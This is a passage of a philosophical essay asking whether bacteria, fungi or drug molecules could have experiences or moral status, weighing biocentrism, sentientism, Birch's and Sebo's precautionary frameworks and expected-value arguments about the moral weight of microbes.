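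Another reply is to stress the word "simple", because human brains are not simple. However, complexity alone is not enough for a mind, since a thunderstorm is complex too. Whether something is simple also depends partly on the observer. Dennett discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians understand us as easily as a clever engineer understands a thermostat. They can predict share prices days ahead by following the particles on Wall Street, without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy. Dennett argues that they would miss a real pattern, because countless different finger movements could have placed the same order. A burn would also still hurt us, however easily the Martians could predict our behaviour.

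The objection also exposes an ambiguity in Woodruff's argument, which rules out sentience as an extra cause but not as part of the mechanism itself. Reber does not claim that it is an extra cause. A physicist can explain why a balloon expands in the sun by describing how its molecules move, without mentioning temperature. The balloon is still warm, because its warmth consists of that movement. Similarly, if experience consists of certain physical processes, a full account of those processes already includes it under another name. Woodruff can reasonably ask which part of the mechanism is the sentience, but he cannot expect to find out just by inspecting the mechanism, because this does not work for neurons either. Scientists connect certain brain activity with pain only because people say when they are in pain.

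Biologists dropped the idea that living things need a "vital force" when they could explain life without it. This history might support Woodruff if consciousness were like life, but Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, think the comparison fails. In their view, once biologists have confirmed that something has all the observable properties of living things, there is no further question of whether it is alive. But even if something had all the observable properties of conscious things, they argue, we could still ask whether it was conscious. Some philosophers disagree and expect this question to disappear too, but even they would have to say which observable properties amount to experience before concluding that bacteria lack them.

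### Which mechanism is it?

The best reply to the parity objection is that some mechanisms in the human body are accompanied by experience and others aren't, and researchers can compare them. Robinson and colleagues point out that damage to certain brain regions can alter or end consciousness, and that electrically stimulating such regions produces sensations. In one experiment, researchers reconstructed a Pink Floyd song from recordings of listeners' brain activity. By contrast, a spinal reflex can move a limb without the person feeling anything.

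This suggests a better argument from mechanism:

1. In the cases we can check, experience goes with certain features of the mechanism.
2. The mechanism in bacteria lacks those features.
3. So bacteria probably have no experiences.

This version of the argument does not apply equally to humans, because human brains have those features. It also shows why finding the same ingredients in a simple system is not enough to show that it has a mind. The chemical GABA carries messages between neurons in our brains, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims towards it. But Robinson and colleagues explain that the bacterium has a receptor for GABA because plant roots release it, and that it uses the chemical to find roots to infect.

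The conclusion is only probable, because every case we can check involves a brain, and some features of brains may not be necessary for experience. The argument is stronger when a system lacks nearly all the features that anyone has proposed as necessary than when it lacks one feature that a disputed theory requires.

### No evidence, evidence against and proof

If you glance around a friend's living room and see neither a grand piano nor a lost coin, you have excellent evidence that there is no piano but hardly any that there is no coin, because you would probably have missed a coin. If you had never visited, you would have no evidence about either. Likewise, "no evidence for a mind" is evidence against a mind only if researchers have looked carefully for something a mind would probably have produced. The phrase can also mean that they have barely looked.

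Because of the problem of other minds, nobody can prove that a bacterium has no experiences. The same is true of a teaspoon, so this lack of proof is a poor reason to take the possibility of bacterial experience seriously.

We can be practically certain that a thermostat feels nothing. People designed it, so we know the whole mechanism, and a simple feedback loop is almost the only feature it has that is linked to experience in theories of consciousness. The main reason for any doubt is integrated information theory, on which a thermostat may have a trace of experience.

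The argument from behaviour does not apply to a drug molecule, because the behaviour belongs to the person or animal that took the drug. Saying that morphine "wants" to reach a receptor predicts nothing that chemistry does not already predict. Since the molecule does not regulate itself, we can be practically certain that it has no experiences. Integrated information theory might imply that it has some, but the same would be true of harmless molecules, so this would have nothing to do with a drug's power to change minds.

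The evidence against experience in bacteria is good, but weaker than the evidence against it in the thermostat. Biologists understand chemotaxis in great detail and have found nothing in it like the processes that accompany experience in humans. But chemotaxis is only part of what the cell does, and nobody has ruled out a link between self-maintenance and feeling. One can therefore be very confident, but not certain, that bacteria feel nothing.

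For fungi, "no evidence for a mind" is a better description than "strong evidence against one". The argument from mechanism lacks its first premise here, because nobody can fully explain how a mycelium coordinates its growth or what its electrical activity does. There is some evidence against experience, since fungi have no known structure that resembles a brain in the relevant ways, and local growth could explain much of what they do. It is reasonable to think that they probably have no experiences, but with less confidence than for bacteria, because biologists know less about how fungi work. The case against a single fungal mind would become stronger if each part of a mycelium turned out to respond only to its immediate neighbours, and weaker if signals from distant parts turned out to compete for control of the whole network.

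## Could a fungus or a microbe matter morally?

Hardly anyone thinks bacteria matter morally for their own sake. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022) that there is no "microbe rights" movement and that virtually nobody feels guilty about taking an antibiotic. Yet he presumes that we shouldn't casually destroy microbes if we found them on an icy moon of Jupiter or Saturn. Both reactions could be right. Alien microbes would be valuable to scientists, whether or not they matter for their own sake. Or perhaps all microbes matter slightly for their own sake, but a sick patient's need for medicine easily outweighs this. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what gives a being moral status.

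### Feeling, living and being a person

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer and enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does it no harm, because nothing done to it can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer. On this view, called sentientism, a fungus matters morally only if it has experiences that feel good or bad.

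Even if integrated information theory is right and parts of a fungus are conscious, it does not follow that they matter morally. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) considers an animal whose only experience is something like white noise, and doubts that it deserves higher priority than a similar animal with no experience. He makes an exception for an imaginary being that never feels good or bad but consciously reflects on its goals and endorses them. A mycelium with only faint, neutral experience would neither feel good or bad nor reflect on its goals.

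In 1978, Kenneth Goodpaster objected to sentientism on the grounds that pain and pleasure evolved because they help animals stay alive, so it seems odd that they should matter morally when the life they protect does not. But a capacity can be valuable for reasons other than the one it evolved for. Taste probably evolved to guide animals to nutritious food, yet someone who enjoys a meal gains more than nutrients. Most people would also see little benefit to themselves in their body living on for decades after they had permanently lost consciousness.

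Goodpaster and Paul Taylor defended biocentrism, the view that every living thing has moral status. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Taylor called each organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities work together to keep it alive and let it reproduce. Drought is bad for an oak whether or not the oak feels anything, so the oak has a good of its own. Likewise, having no wood to digest is bad for a mycelium and bleach is bad for a bacterium, so they also have a good of their own.

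One objection is that nobody could live by this ethic, since people kill bacteria whenever they wash their hands. Taylor allowed people to defend themselves against harmful organisms. This covers using an antibiotic to kill the bacteria that cause an infection, but less clearly covers the harmless gut bacteria that the drug also kills. Goodpaster gave a more helpful reply by separating whether something deserves consideration from how much it deserves, so a bacterium could count for very little.

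Birch thinks any reasonable version of biocentrism must go further and give sentient beings absolute priority. In his view, a vet should give antibiotics to a dog with an infected wound however many bacteria die, and it would be a mistake even to ask how many. This priority makes biocentrism possible to live by, but it means that a non-sentient fungus's moral claim can decide a case only when no sentient being has anything at stake.

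The philosopher John Basl argues against the idea that non-sentient organisms have a good of their own in the morally relevant sense. An oak has no intentions, so Basl argues in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* that biocentrists have to explain its goals by natural selection. On this account, its roots have the goal of finding water because finding water helped earlier oaks survive and reproduce. But artefacts also go through a kind of selection, since manufacturers keep the designs that work. According to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, Basl concludes that an ethic on this basis would also have to include "everything from can openers to computers".

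A biocentrist might reply that a can opener's purpose belongs to the people who use it. But brewers have bred yeast for their own purposes, and biocentrists would hardly say that brewer's yeast no longer has a good of its own. A better reply seems to be that a yeast cell continually rebuilds itself and a can opener doesn't. Basl considers this kind of account unsuitable for defending biocentrism. It distinguishes yeast from can openers but doesn't explain why self-maintenance should create a moral claim in something that feels nothing. Blowing out a candle wrongs nobody, even though the flame helps to keep itself going by melting the wax it burns.

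In *The Value of Microorganisms* (2005), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues directly that microbes have value. He bases this value on conation, or striving, which even a single bacterium shows in some sense when it swims towards food. He accepts that protecting individual microbes is impossible, and says that at this level the ethic "can only be regulative". Goodpaster had used "regulative" to describe a principle that shapes people's attitudes even if they cannot always act on it. Such a principle could still count against destroying microbes for no reason.

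However, if striving without feeling is enough for moral status, a robotic vacuum cleaner that steers around furniture may qualify too. Birch raises this objection against Nicolas Delon and colleagues, who base moral status on agency. They could accept that the vacuum cleaner matters but give it very little weight. Enough vacuum cleaners would then outweigh an animal in agony, unless sentient beings have absolute priority.

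Personhood is a more demanding basis for moral status. For Kant, only rational beings can be wronged. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use John Rawls's political definition of a person as someone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Roughly, a person can cooperate with others on fair terms and form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so even a machine without feelings could in principle be a person. No fungus or microbe comes close to having either capacity.

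If only persons had moral status, torturing a dog would not wrong the dog. Kant replied that people who are cruel to animals weaken their own capacity for sympathy and so fail in a duty to themselves. Birch answers that someone with no sympathy to lose would then have no such duty, which can't be right. A better reply is that personhood gives a special kind of moral status, but there are other kinds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not deny that sentience may matter too. So although a fungus is not a person, it might still matter morally for other reasons.

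### The dignity of plants

Switzerland has tried to turn concern for non-sentient life into policy. Its constitution requires lawmakers to respect the "dignity of living beings" when they regulate gene technology. This requirement covers animals, plants and "other organisms", which would include fungi and bacteria. In April 2008 the Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology published a report on what this dignity could mean for plants.

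The committee's members disagreed about why plants might matter, and most would not rule out that plants are sentient. But all agreed that it is wrong to harm plants arbitrarily, for example by cutting the heads off roadside flowers for no reason. A majority also held that people may treat plants as their own survival requires, as long as the treatment is appropriate and they take precautions. Most saw no conflict between a plant's dignity and genetic modification if the plant could still reproduce and adapt by itself. Later that year the committee and the citizens of Switzerland shared an Ig Nobel Prize, a satirical award for work that makes people laugh and then think.

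The flower example supports plants' moral status less strongly than the unanimous vote suggests. Someone who sees a man kicking over a ring of toadstools for fun may disapprove because the man enjoys destruction or has spoiled the sight for other walkers. Neither reason assumes that he has wronged the toadstools. The committee's rule against arbitrary harm requires so little that people can easily accept it while disagreeing completely about what we owe a toadstool.

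### Acting without knowing

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, looks for rules that people can agree on before they have settled these disputes. He proposes asking whether something is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. For a being to count as a sentience candidate, the evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there must be enough evidence to work out what might harm the being and how to prevent it. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

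Sentience is not a realistic possibility just because nobody can rule it out. Birch ranks the theories he thinks have enough evidence behind them from strict to generous. On the strictest, sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. On the most generous, it requires only a midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. The idea that living tissue can feel without a brain falls outside this range. Birch accepts it as a topic for academic discussion, but not as a basis for policy.

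Insects, octopuses and crabs are therefore sentience candidates, while spiders and nematode worms are investigation priorities. Plants and single-celled organisms are neither. Fungi also lack anything like a midbrain, so the same reasoning excludes them. But Birch thinks many sceptics would lose some of their confidence if plants produced results like those from the octopuses that learned to prefer a chamber where they had received a painkiller. A ciliate or fungus that passed a well-controlled version of that test should presumably also make sceptics less confident.

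Birch asks for proportionate precautions to protect candidates, not every measure that might help them. He would have panels of ordinary citizens judge whether a measure is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than is reasonably necessary and fits with how society treats similar cases. He thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling lobsters alive without stunning them first, but doubts that a panel would ban driving because cars kill insects. A panel could not usefully discuss precautions for *E. coli*, because nobody knows what would hurt it, if anything does.

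Jeff Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that people should give at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, because a very wide range of creatures might have moral standing and human activity now affects so many of them. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) argues that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters. He insists only that vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems meet this threshold, but he takes seriously the possibility that plants and microbes do too.

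Sebo's threshold applies to the chance that a being matters on any ground, not just that it is sentient. Suppose someone gives a fungus a one in ten thousand chance of sentience and gives biocentrism a 2 per cent chance of being true (both numbers are invented). The fungus then has about a 2 per cent chance of mattering, which is 20 times the threshold. Almost all of that chance comes from uncertainty about ethics rather than about sentience. Every bacterium and blade of grass would pass the threshold for the same reason. Sebo says that Birch has expressed doubt about this kind of argument and avoids it in his book.

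Birch's approach seems more useful for making laws, since a government that had to consider every bacterium would get no guidance on what to do. But, as Sebo reports, John Adenitire objects that requiring every reasonable view to accept the framework as fair lets defenders of the status quo block reforms. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's and Sebo's books, argues that both men play down how radical their principles are. The implications for microbes are radical because there are so many of them.

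### Forty trillion possible patients

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, estimates how much bacteria might matter morally in *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience*, starting from a figure of 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth. He does not think he can reasonably put the probability that they are sentient below one in a hundred million. If they are, he sees at least a one in a hundred chance that he would give them roughly the moral weight of a large animal. To be cautious, he reduces the value of each bacterium to a trillionth of a human's. Their total value still equals that of 5 × 10¹⁸ humans, hundreds of millions of times the human population. In *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, Tomasik (2017) adds that microbes carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the metabolism in soil, so even tiny concern for them could have immense implications.

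The same calculation works for the bacteria in one person, of which there are about 4 × 10¹³, or 40 trillion:

expected total = N × p × w

Here *N* is the number of bacteria and *p* is the probability that they are sentient. The weight *w* is how much one bacterium's life would count, compared with a human life, if bacteria were sentient. All the probabilities and weights in the table are invented.

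| Probability of sentience | Weight per cell | Expected total, in human lives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One millionth | 40,000 |
| One in a million | One millionth | 40 |
| One in a million | One billionth | 0.04 |
| One in a billion | One billionth | 0.00004 |

The bacteria outweigh the person who carries them if *p* × *w* is greater than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nothing we know about bacteria shows whether the true figure is above or below that. An online post, *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on ...*, gives single-celled organisms called archaea a 0.462 per cent chance of sentience and, if they are sentient, a range of welfare at least 0.8 per cent as wide as a human's. If each bacterium counted for that much, the result would be more extreme than any in the table, and the bacteria in one body would outweigh about 1.5 billion people.

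Suppose a patient will die without an antibiotic that will kill a tenth of their bacteria. With a weight of a millionth (the second row of the table), the expected loss from treatment is four human lives, so the doctor should let the patient die. With a weight of a billionth (the third row), it is 0.004 of a life, so the doctor should treat. The decision depends entirely on which weight someone chose.

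Killing bacteria may not even be bad for bacteria as a whole. Tomasik points out that the food they would have eaten usually feeds other bacteria later, so killing them early may only increase the number of deaths. He also suggests that cremation prevents bacterial suffering, because a buried body feeds many bacteria that would never have existed otherwise. If their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, letting the patient die and decompose could be worse for bacteria too.

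The simple calculation also leaves out the patient's own cells. If single cells might count morally, so might the roughly 30 trillion in the patient's body, as Tomasik recognises. If every cell counts equally, the antibiotic would kill 4 trillion bacteria but save more than seven times as many human cells, at least for a while. Someone who believes that every living cell is conscious therefore has a reason to prescribe it.

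### Must anyone accept the total?

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) calls the problem "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger asks you for ten dollars and promises to return twenty tomorrow. You refuse, so he promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your trust in him shrinks, then under standard decision theory, you should eventually hand over the money. With microbes, the enormous population corresponds to the enormous promise.

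One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this can be dangerous when many separate risks add up. If a factory exposes each of a billion people to a separate one in a million risk of death, some deaths are almost certain, and the total will probably be about a thousand. But the bacteria in one body are much alike, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. In the second row of the table, the figure of 40 lives is an average of a one in a million chance that the true total is 40 million and a 999,999 in a million chance that it is zero. A person could sensibly ignore that one in a million chance without ignoring the factory's risk, although any exact cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

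The figures can also reasonably be doubted. People who estimate the chance of rain can check how often they were right, but nobody can do this for bacterial sentience, and no experiment can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion. Sebo replies that we have very little knowledge rather than none, so the possibility may still deserve some weight. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding argues that priorities should depend on whether the probability and weight of bacterial suffering are large enough to compete with other suffering, not on whether we can rule out bacterial suffering.

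Tomasik himself thinks the argument fails because of the two-envelopes problem. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a bacterium counts as much as a human and a 99 per cent chance that it counts for a trillionth as much. If we take a human as the unit, the bacterium's average value is about 0.01, so a hundred bacteria equal one person. If we take a bacterium as the unit, the human's average value is about 990 billion, so it takes nearly a trillion bacteria to equal one person. The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of about ten billion, even though the beliefs are the same. According to Tomasik, this problem affects uncertainty about moral weights, not uncertainty about facts.

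Tomasik prefers to see sentience as a matter of degree and to give bacteria a very tiny weight. He would probably let vast numbers of them live and die to spare one mouse, or even one mosquito. He avoids the alarming conclusion by first judging how much the bacteria should count in total, then choosing a weight small enough to match. That may be the sensible order, since people have firmer views about the dog and its infection than about the value of one bacterium.

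The remaining way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that tiny experiences add up to something large. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one person's death. If they are right, no number of faint bacterial discomforts could outweigh a patient's life, even if bacteria were certainly sentient. But it is hard to say at what point experiences stop adding up. It seems worse for a thousand people to suffer an injury than for one person to suffer a slightly more painful one. Repeating that step with ever milder injuries leads to the conclusion that an immense number of pinpricks is worse than one person's agony. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps.

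Sebo thinks that utilitarians, who aim to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, should accept in theory that microbes could take priority over humans. He thinks they may avoid this in practice because they know so little about how to help microbes. The case for a strict limit on adding up welfare across individuals seems stronger to me than he allows, but it does not depend on anything about microbes. So someone who accepts unlimited adding for humans cannot reject it only for microbes.

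### Why a drug has no claim of its own

None of these grounds for moral status applies to a drug molecule. It has no feelings, no life to maintain and no view of what makes life worthwhile, and it doesn't strive even in the limited sense that a bacterium does.

Basl's argument about artefacts might seem to make drugs candidates for moral status again, because chemists select molecules that lower blood pressure and discard those that don't, much as manufacturers select can openers. If selection were enough to give something a good of its own, a blood pressure pill would have one, and letting it expire unused would frustrate its purpose. Few people would accept this, so the example counts against basing moral status on selection.

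Integrated information theory might imply that some molecules have a trace of experience, but nothing suggests that this experience would feel good or bad. If a healer is right that a spirit watches over a sacred plant, people might owe respect to the spirit, but this would not give the DMT in the plant a moral claim of its own. The moral questions about a drug concern the people and animals it affects, not the drug itself. For example, someone who destroys a hospital's morphine seriously wrongs the patients who need it.

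### Protecting fungi for other reasons

People can have reasons to protect a fungus without believing that it feels anything. A forester might protect a wood-rotting fungus for the sake of the forest, and many trees depend on fungi around their roots. Psilocybin mushrooms were sacred to the healer María Sabina, so destroying the place where they grew would have wronged her and her community. A rare species may also be worth preserving for its beauty, or because its extinction would be permanent.

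The case for protecting microbes is similar. Cockell and Jones (2009), in *Advancing the case for microbial conservation*, begin with the high instrumental value of microbes, meaning their usefulness to the rest of the living world. Such reasons usually support protecting communities and habitats, since individual microbes die constantly whatever anyone does. For example, Australia protects the stromatolites of Shark Bay, rocky mounds that microbes build layer by layer, without protecting each cell.

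Rizk, Jones and colleagues, in *Microbial rights for a planetary age*, propose two kinds of legal protection. "Rights to Microbes" would protect the microbial functions that other life needs to survive. "Rights of Microbes" would recognise microbes as deserving rights in themselves. A government could adopt the first proposal while believing that bacteria feel nothing and have no moral claims. The second needs an argument beyond the importance of microbes to other life, since animals also depend on oxygen, and oxygen has no rights.

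Some philosophers think that species and ecosystems have moral value in themselves, a view called holism. According to a review of Basl's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his argument threatens holism as well as biocentrism. Birch adds that holists have to explain which ecosystems count, since the film of bacteria on a person's teeth is also an ecosystem, and brushing it away seems acceptable.

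Ecological reasons can also favor removing a fungus. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and has driven many species into decline, partly because people have carried it around the world. Conservationists who value fungi for what they do in forests can consistently try to remove this one from ponds where it is killing frogs. If each fungus had a moral claim, they would have to weigh it against the frogs' claims, although on Birch's view the frogs would take priority.
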